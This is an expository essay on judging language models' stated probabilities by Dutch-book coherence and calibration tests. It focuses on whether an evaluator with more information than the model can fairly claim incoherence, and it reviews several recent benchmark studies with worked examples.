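# Testing whether an AI system's probabilities are coherent and calibrated when the evaluator knows more than the system

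## Bets as tests of belief, and the objection from a better-informed bettor

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can state probabilities, like a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. People increasingly act on these probabilities, and researchers test them in two main ways. In a betting test, the evaluator treats each probability as a price and works out whether someone trading at those prices could make money from the model. In a calibration test, the evaluator checks afterwards whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Statisticians and philosophers developed both tests for human forecasters, long before language models existed.

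Researchers now use the betting test on AI systems. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, mostly about the chances of various stock returns, and used a linear program to find the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes to define how well a model understands a vocabulary by how little a bettor of limited complexity can win from it. Results like these count against a model's reasoning only if the bettor wins because of faults in that reasoning. The bettor might instead win by knowing something the model doesn't.

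### How a credence becomes a price

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. It can be expressed as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A model with a credence of 0.3 in rain should value the rain ticket at 0.3. If it buys at that price, it gains 0.7 when it rains and loses 0.3 when it stays dry, so its expected profit by its own credence is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The seller faces the same amounts with the signs reversed, so the model should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the usual assumption that the highest price at which you would buy equals the lowest at which you would sell, and that your credence is that price. Under this assumption, the tester may choose the side and the size of every bet.

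The assumption that people bet according to their beliefs has known exceptions. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus may gamble at odds that do not match their beliefs. Someone may also treat the mere offer of a bet as evidence about the event. Play money solves the first problem but not the second, so some people prefer a "bet or update" rule, under which a forecaster must either accept a bet or change its probability.

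With language models, there is also no actual trading, so Andrews and Sarkar treat their "profits" as a measure of inconsistency, not as financial returns. They attribute the result to the model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything worth calling its true beliefs.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

Suppose a model prices a ticket that pays 1 if it rains today at 0.60, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't at 0.50. The tester sells the model both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the model loses 0.10 whatever the weather. (*Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2020 introductory article from 1000-Word Philosophy, has the same example with the two prices swapped.) If the prices added up to 0.90, the tester would buy both tickets from the model instead and again gain 0.10. The tester can guarantee a profit in this way unless the prices add up to 1.

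A Dutch book is a set of bets, like this one, that uses the model's own prices and loses the model money in every possible outcome. Credences are coherent if they agree with at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a finite set of bets, a Dutch book exists exactly when the model's credences are incoherent, a result that goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. When one exists, recipes like the one for rain produce it.

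The second half holds because every bet has an average gain of zero under a distribution that agrees with the prices. Any combination of bets then also has an average gain of zero, so its gain cannot be negative in every outcome. The argument does not depend on who the bettor is or what the bettor has seen.

### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but useless

Coherent probabilities need not match what happens. A model that gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every morning is coherent, but if it rains on three days in ten, it is also badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent no matter which events the tester asks about. Something similar happened when Dragonevskiy trained models to resist Dutch books. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed almost no measured incoherence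 but was close to maximally confident on most items.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid describes it for weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave rain a probability of about 30%. The weather forecaster who always says 0.9 fails this test. Dawid also points out that a forecaster can pass but be of little use, by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

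In a place where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, who has a barometer, says 0.6 on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and 0.1 on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they contain far more information.

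Statisticians call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds in which an "ideal" forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and a "climatological" one knew only the long-run distribution. Both passed a standard check of calibration. They recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

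Coherence is linked to calibration through the forecaster's own expectations. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Real forecasters are seldom calibrated, and he took this as a difficulty for the theory of coherence. A tester who has evidence of coherence therefore still needs to check the forecasts against results.

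### The coin that only the tester has seen

A tester flips a fair coin, looks at it and covers it. The model is not shown the result and prices a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads at 0.5. The tester buys the ticket from the model if the coin shows heads and sells it one if the coin shows tails. The tester gains 0.5 on every flip, so the model loses 50 over 100 flips, even though 0.5 was the right price given the information it had.

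The model's average loss does not depend on the price. If a foolish model priced heads at 0.9, the tester would gain 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, which again averages 0.5. For any price *p*, the average gain is ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½. So this test cannot distinguish a sensible model from a foolish one, however many flips the tester adds.

A bettor with only partial knowledge can also profit, though by less. Suppose the forecaster with the barometer trades one ticket a day with the forecaster who always says 0.3, buying on the 40 days that look wet and selling on the other 60. The purchases cost 12 and pay out 24, while the sales bring in 18 and cost 6 in payouts. The forecaster with the barometer makes 24 over the 100 days, even though the other forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

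The coin bets are not a Dutch book, though, and a comparison with the rain tickets makes the difference plain:

| Bets at the model's prices | Model's result in one outcome | Model's result in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Buys "rain" at 0.6 and "no rain" at 0.5 | Rain: −0.10 | No rain: −0.10 |
| Sells "heads" at 0.5 | Heads: −0.50 | Tails: +0.50 |

The tester who saw heads chose the bet in the bottom row because of that result. If the coin had landed tails, the same bet would have made the model money. Hájek makes the general point that a bookie who knows how every bet will turn out can win money from you in the actual circumstances, but cannot expose you to losses "come what may".

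### The objection, premise by premise

Written out, the objection from the better-informed bettor runs as follows.

1. A betting test infers a fault in the model's credences from the fact that a bettor wins against them.
2. A bettor can win because the credences are faulty, but also because the bettor has information that the model lacks.
3. The winnings alone do not reveal which of these happened.
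4. So the inference to a fault is sound only if the evaluator's information is no greater than the model's.

The second premise is plainly true of the coin but much less clearly true of Dutch books, because knowledge of outcomes cannot make a set of bets lose in every outcome. Anyone who raises the objection against a Dutch book therefore has to name some other kind of knowledge that the tester used.

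The conclusion is also slightly too strong. An evaluator can know more than the model and still run a fair test, as long as that knowledge doesn't affect the test. Someone who has seen the coin but bets on heads every time, by a rule fixed before the flip, has no advantage. A test can also be unfair when the evaluator hasn't seen the coin, if an assistant who has seen it cancels the evaluator's losing bets. It is therefore better to restrict the procedure than the person. Under this equal-information condition, no part of the evaluator's choice of questions, bets or timing may depend on facts the model lacks.

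Calibration tests also need to restrict the information the tester uses. In Dawid's theorem, the tester can choose almost any set of days on which to compare forecasts with results, but the decision to include a day must depend only on what was known the day before. Without that restriction the theorem fails, because a tester could include only dry days, and the frequency of rain on those days would be zero whatever the forecaster had said.

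The objection that the bettor has better information matters when an evaluator wants to say that a model reasoned badly with what it had. It matters less to a user choosing between competing forecasters, which is the position Gneiting and colleagues take. That user cares about absolute performance, whatever information each forecaster has, and would choose the barometer's owner if the owner's forecasts were better.

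### What the model has to go on

Applying the condition requires some account of the model's information set. A party's information set is everything it can use when it states a probability or chooses a bet. For a language model, this begins with the training data, the text it learned from. Andrews and Sarkar chose stock dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, because their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, came out on August 5, so its training data was unlikely to include the results. Several of their other models had later training cutoffs and may have been trained on the results.

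The prompt adds whatever information the tester chooses to show. In this study, that was 60 days of past returns with their dates and standard deviation, usually without the company's name. Tools can add more, such as today's news if the model can search the web.

Memory of earlier questions belongs on the list because it affects whether a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on this question. A coherent forecaster who knows the outcomes of all earlier events should always expect to be calibrated. When the order of the events makes no difference to the forecaster, one who gets no such feedback should expect to be calibrated only if the events also seem independent of one another. A model that answers each question in a fresh session, with no record of how earlier forecasts turned out, gets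 no such feedback.

Whether a model's computing budget counts as part of its information is contentious. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. On that view, two models with the same text but different budgets do not have the same information. This seems right, but an evaluator who treats every step the model failed to take as missing information will never find a fault. A workable approach is to fix the resources before the test (the prompt, the tools and the length of answer allowed) and to count a failure to use them, such as wrongly adding two numbers given in the prompt, as the model's error rather than a lack of information.

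### Outcomes, logic and the model's own answers

The tester's knowledge beyond this can be about outcomes, as with the coin, about logic and mathematics, or about the model itself. Knowledge of outcomes biases any test in which the tester picks sides or questions after seeing results, but it doesn't help the tester build a Dutch book.

An evaluator who knows more logic or mathematics than the system can sometimes use that knowledge to guarantee a profit against it. Fermat's Last Theorem is true in every possible outcome, so an evaluator who knows this can buy a ticket on it at 0.9 and gain 0.1 for certain. Yet someone who had never heard of the proof could reasonably have set that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* finds it somewhat plausible that a Dutch book carries weight only if the bookie needs no special knowledge. It also offers the reply that whether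 beliefs are inconsistent does not depend on what anybody knows, even if whether the believer is unreasonable does. Hájek's version of the argument avoids the problem by addressing an ideal agent who knows all logical truths. No language model is such an agent, and Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A sure loss of this sort shows that the model's credences are inconsistent, but an evaluator needs a further argument about what the model could have worked out before calling this bad reasoning.

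The tester may also know about the model's own answers and behaviour, such as what it said to another user or how its price moves when the question comes in a different format. The classical bookie has some of this knowledge by design. On the usual assumption, as Hájek describes it, the bookie knows your betting prices but no more than you do about contingent matters (facts that could have been otherwise). This is fair between people, since someone who has just priced rain at 0.6 remembers it when asked about no rain. In their main set-up, Andrews and Sarkar send every question to a separate session, to imitate different users asking. If one session answers 0.6 and another 0.5, only the tester can see that the answers are inconsistent. A strict reading of the equal-information condition would forbid the bet, while a looser one lets the tester use only the model's own prices and elementary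 logic.

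## Sure-loss tests that use only the model's answers and logic

To profit from the two rain tickets, the tester needed only their prices and the knowledge that it would either rain or not. A Dutch book pays the tester in every possible outcome, so knowing the actual outcome doesn't help in building one.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, stipulates that the bettor knows the agent's odds but "has no information about the world the agent lacks". He argues that the sure loss only dramatises a fault that exists before anyone bets. The agent values the same thing in two different ways, which he calls "divided-mind inconsistency". For example, a model that prices a ticket on "no rain" at 0.50 has in effect priced a ticket on "rain" at 0.50 too, because the two tickets together always pay exactly 1. If it also prices "rain" at 0.60, the tester can sell it rain at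 0.60, buy rain back at 0.50 and keep the 0.10. Armendt adds that the inconsistency can be a minor flaw, or an understandable one in a complex situation.

### A bookie who sees only a table of credences

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes more exactly what the bookie knows. Her bookie sees a "credence spreadsheet", which lists the agent's claims in one column and the credence in each claim in the next, and knows nothing else about the world. The agent is incoherent if the bookie can use this table alone to design bets that the agent would accept as fair but that are certain to lose the agent money. Mahtani limits the bookie in this way because whether a set of credences is coherent depends only on the credences themselves.

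For a language model, the table is a file of questions and stated probabilities. An evaluator can enforce Mahtani's restriction by giving the file to a program that has no access to news or results.

Even this table contains facts about the world, though, because an agent's credences are themselves facts about the world, and the agent may be unsure of them. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte has a credence of exactly 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookie who can read both entries gives her 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if her credence about London is 0.75. It is, so she pays out 1 and loses 0.20.

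Peter Milne, who gave a slightly more complicated example in 1991, agreed that in a Dutch book the bookie must profit in every possible outcome. But he held that once the bookie has seen the agent's credences, outcomes in which the agent has different credences are no longer possible. On this reading, the bookie has made a Dutch book against Charlotte, and could make one against anybody who is less than certain of their own credences. Mahtani thinks this verdict is wrong, because people can be coherent without being certain of their blood group or whether they are in love, and she sees no reason to treat credences differently.

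She solves this by hiding the meanings of the words from the bookie. The bookie can still see that one claim is the negation of another, but not what "whale" or "credence" means. A set of bets counts against the agent only if it loses under every interpretation of such words. The bets on rain count against the agent, since either "it rains" or its negation is true whatever "rains" means. The bet with Charlotte doesn't count against her, because if "credence" meant half of what it actually means, the claim that her credence is 0.75 would be false and she would keep the 0.80.

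This version of the test has a gap, which Mahtani discusses in a footnote. The claim that at least two things exist contains only logical words, so hiding meanings doesn't disguise it. A bookie who knows it is true could take money from someone with a credence of 0.6 in it, although that person is deluded rather than incoherent. She suggests forbidding the bookie from having any other knowledge that rules out a logically possible world.

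In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust objects that hiding meanings from the bookie lets too many confused agents avoid a sure loss. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.4 to "Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy", but only 0.2 to "Ann is taller than Cy". This person seems as confused as someone who misprices bets on rain, yet a bookie who doesn't know what "taller" means can't exploit the mistake. Pust also defends the original verdict on Charlotte, because people can examine their own credences by introspection, but not their blood group. He thinks a Dutch book should reveal a failure that one can detect without empirical information about anything beyond the agent's credences.

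Pust's boundary suits tests of language models better, because an evaluator has to understand "below −1" to know that it excludes "at least 1". His point about introspection is harder to apply to language models. A model that answers in a fresh session has no record of its answers in another one, so a wrong guess about those answers may only show that it couldn't see them. It is simplest to leave questions about the model's own probabilities out of a coherence test. All of Andrews and Sarkar's questions are about stock returns, so the dispute over Charlotte doesn't affect their results.

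### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar turn the bookie's task into a calculation. They first divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. For a stock's next-day return, *z*, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, they use four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Each question is about one of these ranges or a combination of them. There are 14 such questions, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

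A matrix *M* records how the events and outcomes are related. Each row stands for an event and each column for an outcome, and the entry *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. If the model prices event *i* at *p*ᵢ and the tester stakes *b*ᵢ on it, the tester pays *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and receives *b*ᵢ if the event happens. The tester's gain from this bet in outcome *j* is therefore *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ). A negative stake means that the tester sells the ticket. The arbitrage profit is then

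max over bets *b* with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ].

The tester chooses the set of bets with the best worst-case result. The limit on the total stake stops the tester from inflating a small profit by betting more. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Its only inputs are the model's prices and the matrix, so the tester doesn't need to know what the stock did.

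Andrews and Sarkar give an example from one particularly incoherent set of answers. The model priced a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, a return between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and a return between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The two narrower ranges make up the wider one, so their prices should add up to its price, but they add up to only 0.7833. The tester buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells the model a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. That leaves the tester 0.0111 ahead, and the later payouts always cancel:

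| Return | Payout on −1 to 0 (bought) | Payout on 0 to 1 (bought) | Payout on −1 to 1 (sold) | Tester's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |
| −1 to 0 | +⅓ | 0 | −⅓ | 0.0111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | +⅓ | −⅓ | 0.0111 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |

The same number also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. Raising the two narrow prices by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly apart from rounding. No smaller adjustment would work, because the three prices together must close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one must move by at least a third of that.

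Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities are always equal. Suppose an opponent sees the tester's bets and then chooses a probability distribution π over the outcomes to make the tester's average gain as low as possible. The opponent does best by putting all the probability on the tester's worst outcome, because an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. The arbitrage profit is therefore the value of a game between the tester and the opponent. The gain is linear in each player's choice, and both sets of choices are compact and convex, so by the minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent moves first.

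Once the opponent has chosen π, event *i* has the probability (*M*π)ᵢ. The tester does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, and on average gains exactly that distance. The opponent, expecting this, chooses the distribution that makes the largest distance as small as possible:

arbitrage profit = min over distributions π of [ max over events *i* of |(*M*π)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ].

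Every coherent forecast comes from some distribution π, so the arbitrage profit is the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent forecast. It is zero exactly when the prices are coherent. For example, the rain prices of 0.60 and 0.50 have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, and the nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45.

The score also depends on which events the evaluator asks about. Adding an event can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, since the evaluator can always choose not to bet on that event. A score of zero shows only that the model was coherent on the questions in the test.

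### Scores for 15 models

The main comparison uses 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 randomly chosen trading dates. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Andrews and Sarkar also used for their experiments with different kinds of prompt, gave 345,500 of the 365,100 answers. The other 14 models each answered the 14 questions once for every stock-day, or 1,400 answers per model.

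GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.002 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding can't explain profits that large, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that level can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, which is about as bad as pricing both rain and no rain at 0.7 for the same day.

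Andrews and Sarkar also checked the forecasts against what the stocks did, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although their arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for 101 of the 105 possible pairs when comparing arbitrage profits, but for only 32 pairs when comparing Brier scores. This is probably partly because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves a good forecaster little room to score better than the others.

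The rankings by coherence and accuracy still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't mean that an evaluator can use coherence in place of accuracy. A model that saw the results in training could have a misleadingly good Brier score. If it had memorised every return, its arbitrage profit would also be zero, but that would still be a correct measure of its coherence.

Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added 16 questions about their joint behaviour, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024. Some rise is unsurprising, since extra questions can only help the tester. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were logically connected. The more connected sets included all the parts of a single event (four parts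 for two stocks, two for two days), so the probabilities of the parts had to add up to the probability of the event. Arbitrage profit in these sets was 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

More information about the stock did not reliably make GPT-OSS-120B more coherent. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the arbitrage profit available from its answers, but naming the company raised that profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it considerably. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the profit, while adding notes such as a remark about the user's morning coffee increased it. A model's incoherence therefore does not only reflect a lack of knowledge about the world.

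The method needs no results, so it also works for events that nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average arbitrage profits between 0.0070 and 0.0080. But all these figures concern stock returns, and the ranking of the 15 models might differ on other subjects or with other prompts.

### Ten separate checks

An earlier test by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, covered a wider range of subjects. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and used GPT-4o to turn them into small groups of logically related questions. They then applied ten checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and an event should be no more probable than anything that follows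 from it. The probability of *P* times the probability of *Q* given *P* should also equal the probability of both.

Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency by a guaranteed profit, but their bettor moves the market price rather than trading tickets at fixed prices. A bettor who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 0.18, if the event happens, and loses about 0.22 if it doesn't.

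Suppose a model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The bettor moves these to coherent prices, *q* and 1 − *q*. If the event happens, the bettor gains log(*q*/0.5) on the event and log(*q*/0.4) on the negation, since the model gave the negation a 0.4 chance of being false. If the event doesn't happen, the gains are log((1 − *q*)/0.5) and log((1 − *q*)/0.6). The guaranteed profit is largest when the two totals are equal, which happens when *q* is about 0.449 and the bettor gains about 0.010 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, so this pair of answers narrowly fails. They allow some tolerance because a forecaster who says 48% on one run and 50% on the next isn't completely flawed.

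The two measures can disagree about which answers are worse. On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, prices of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation have the same arbitrage profit as prices of 0.89 and 0.01, which is 0.05, because both pairs miss 1 by 0.10. On the logarithmic measure, the second pair scores about 0.057, more than five times as much as the first. Paleka and colleagues prefer this because giving something a 1% chance when your other answer implies 11% is a larger mistake than giving it 50% when your other answer implies 40%. This is a good reason to use their measure for rare events. Andrews and Sarkar's score is easier to interpret because it is the number of percentage points by which some price has to move.

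Andrews and Sarkar's method also tests all the prices together. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win and a model gives each 0.4. Any two of these prices could be right, because they add to only 0.8, but all three add to 1.2. A tester who looks at the candidates two at a time will miss the problem, but the linear program finds a profit of 0.067 per unit staked.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their consistency with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Consistency and accuracy were positively correlated overall. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. It did better on the checks it was designed to satisfy, but not on others, and its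 forecasts were no more accurate, so making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate.

### Facts that enter through the list of outcomes

The linear program uses only prices and a matrix, but the person who draws up the matrix can build outside knowledge into it. Suppose three candidates are running in an election, and a model prices a win for A at 0.45, for B at 0.45 and for C at 0.10. The evaluator has just heard that C has withdrawn, but the model doesn't have this information. The evaluator buys one ticket each on A and B for a total of 0.90 and collects 1 whichever of them wins.

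This looks like a Dutch book only because the evaluator has deleted the column for C. With that column in the matrix, the two tickets lose 0.90 if C wins, and the largest guaranteed profit is zero. Without it, the linear program gives an arbitrage profit of 0.10 per unit staked, which the evaluator can earn just by selling the model a ticket on C. The model's prices add up to 1 and match a probability distribution over the three results it had reason to consider, so the profit comes entirely from the evaluator's extra information and doesn't show incoherence.

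Bookmakers face the same problem. In an example from MDWiki's *Dutch book theorems*, a gambler bets $100, $50 and $40 on three horses after a fourth has withdrawn, and makes $10 whichever wins. If the fourth horse had run, the gambler would have had to bet another $20 to cover it, and would have lost $10.

If evaluators may delete outcomes freely, they can make a Dutch book against almost anyone. An evaluator who has seen the covered coin land heads could delete the column for tails, which would make buying heads at 0.5 a sure win. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, a later paper by Mahtani, considers the extreme case in which the list contains only the actual world, so that every agent who isn't omniscient is open to a Dutch book. She concludes that Dutch book theorems can't justify any principle of rationality, because someone first has to choose the list, and choosing it because it gives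 the right verdicts would be circular.

An evaluator can avoid much of this circularity by writing the list of outcomes before seeing the model's answers and basing it on the information the model had. The list should include every outcome unless the wording of the questions excludes it or the prompt tells the model that it can't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar restriction in the philosophical argument, where one response to bets on known facts is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts. The evaluator's rule is slightly looser because it also allows facts given to the model.

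If the evaluator is unsure whether an outcome is possible, they should keep it. An extra column can't raise the guaranteed profit and may lower it, because the bets could lose in one more outcome, so keeping an impossible outcome by mistake can only favour the model. For elections, this usually means adding a column for "somebody else".

When two events can't both happen, probabilities that total more than 1 are always incoherent, but probabilities that total less than 1 are incoherent only if one of the events must happen. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning a presidential election. A tester can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party that pays 1 if that party wins. The tester receives 1.20 and pays out at most 1, even if a third party wins. If the forecaster had said 45% for each, the tester would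 have to buy both tickets for 0.90, and would lose that amount if a third party won.

Under the same rule, the evaluator can repair the test with the withdrawn candidate by telling the model that C has withdrawn and asking for all three prices again. If the model still prices C at 0.10, the evaluator can delete the column, and the resulting loss counts against the model. Telling the model is better than assuming it knows, even if the withdrawal was in the news before its training ended.

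Facts about names need the same treatment. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, and many philosophers think there is no possible world in which Orwell exists and isn't Blair. An evaluator who therefore left the outcome in which Orwell and Blair are different people off the list could make a sure profit from anybody who had never heard of the pen name. Pust argues that rationality alone doesn't require certainty about truths of this kind, which people can learn only from experience. Under the rule, that outcome stays on the list unless the prompt mentions the pen name. Mathematical truths are harder to classify, since a model might be able to work them out without being told.

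Andrews and Sarkar's four ranges cover every possible return, so their list needs almost no outside facts, though it does assume that the stock will trade the next day. They selected only stocks with at least five more days of trading. The model couldn't have known this, and if it allowed for a trading halt, its probabilities for the four ranges might add up to slightly less than 1. This effect must be tiny over a single day, but a company could easily leave the stock exchange within ten years, so for their long-range questions they told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed.

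## When the evaluator sees all the answers and the model sees one question

Even with a fair list of outcomes, the evaluator has more information than the model. In Andrews and Sarkar's main set-up, for example, the model gets each question in a separate session, so it sees only one row of the table of answers that the evaluator uses.

A forecaster can be coherent without seeing its other answers. For example, a short program could take a stock's 60 past returns and report the fraction that fell in the range it is asked about. If 9 of the 60 returns were below −1, one copy of the program would give "below −1" a probability of 0.15, and another copy would give "not below −1" a probability of 0.85. The copies share no memory, but they apply the same rule to the same data, so their answers to all 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's questions would be coherent.

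The sessions in that experiment also had the same data about the stock, so inconsistent prices across sessions show that the model's forecasting method changes with the question. In one variant, Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count the past returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment. The first two steps alone would have given coherent prices, but the arbitrage profit rose considerably.

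### Separate chats and a single dialogue

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, directly compared the two ways of asking. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public set of questions about future events, and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, a stricter version of an event can't be more probable than a looser one, and two wordings of the same event must have the same probability. They put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, first in a new chat each time and then in a single dialogue where the model could see the earlier questions and answers.

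These are some of Gemini's answers from separate chats, with the profit that a tester could guarantee by trading one ticket on each question:

| First question | Price | Second question | Price | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 0.35 | Will China not do so? | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 0.60 | Will it control at least 75%? | 0.80 | 0.20 |
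| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 0.03 | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Across separate chats, more than half the scenarios were exploitable for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, the rate fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but lack a common representation that lasts from one chat to the next.

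The rates for separate chats probably make the problem look worse than it is. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation, and they used a temperature of 0.7, at which answers vary randomly. A model might therefore give 0.30 and 0.35 to the same question. Each scenario for the second rule also had six thresholds, which makes 15 pairs of prices, and a scenario failed if even one pair was in the wrong order.

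Some of the "equivalent" wordings also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's probabilities of 0.70 for blocking and 0.60 for striking down are sensible, but the test scores them as a violation.

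An evaluator can measure how much of a model's incoherence is random by repeating each question several times, word for word. When Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes, and averaging the passes reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly. Chance therefore explains little of that model's incoherence.

### Why asking together helps

Andrews and Sarkar's experiments suggest that grouping questions in a prompt helps only if they are the right questions. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the arbitrage profit. Asking about each event alongside its complement also lowered the profit, but pairing events that were only loosely related raised it.

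The structure of the pairs explains much of this. A model that sees "below −1" next to "not below −1" can make the two prices add up to 1. It still can't check whether its prices for two narrow ranges add up to its price for the combined range, because those questions are in other sessions. With a loosely related pair, such as "below 0" and "between −1 and 1", almost any two prices are compatible, so the model can't use one to check the other.

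The gap between separate and joint questions also appears in newer models, though a different test found it to be small. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models short character sketches, including one of Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The models then estimated the probability of statements such as "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck" and "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club". The second can't be more probable than the first. Jhang subtracted the probability given to the single statement from the probability given to the combined one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, this difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the statements were in separate calls. All the estimates were below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as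 the smallest effect of interest. They are averages, so they don't show how often a model rated the combined statement as more probable.

Joint questions let the model see both the related questions and its own earlier answers, so it can get the second price by subtraction. Suppose Gemini starts a dialogue with the blockade question, answers 0.35 as it did in a fresh chat, and then prices "no blockade" at 0.65. In another dialogue it starts with "no blockade", answers 0.88, and then prices a blockade at 0.12. Both dialogues are coherent, but the probability of a blockade is almost three times as high in the first as in the second. To test whether seeing the related questions is enough to make the model's answers coherent, an evaluator could list them all in every session but ask for only one price.

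A model's answers can also agree with each other but fit the evidence less well. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave six models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere, either one value at a time or all in one response. Values given in one response were more coherent with each other but less faithful to the given points. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors carrying forward, because each new value builds on the ones before it. They asked for quick answers without written reasoning, so models that reason first may do better. Still, an evaluator who finds high coherence in a single session should check the answers against the evidence before treating the coherence as a sign of good reasoning.

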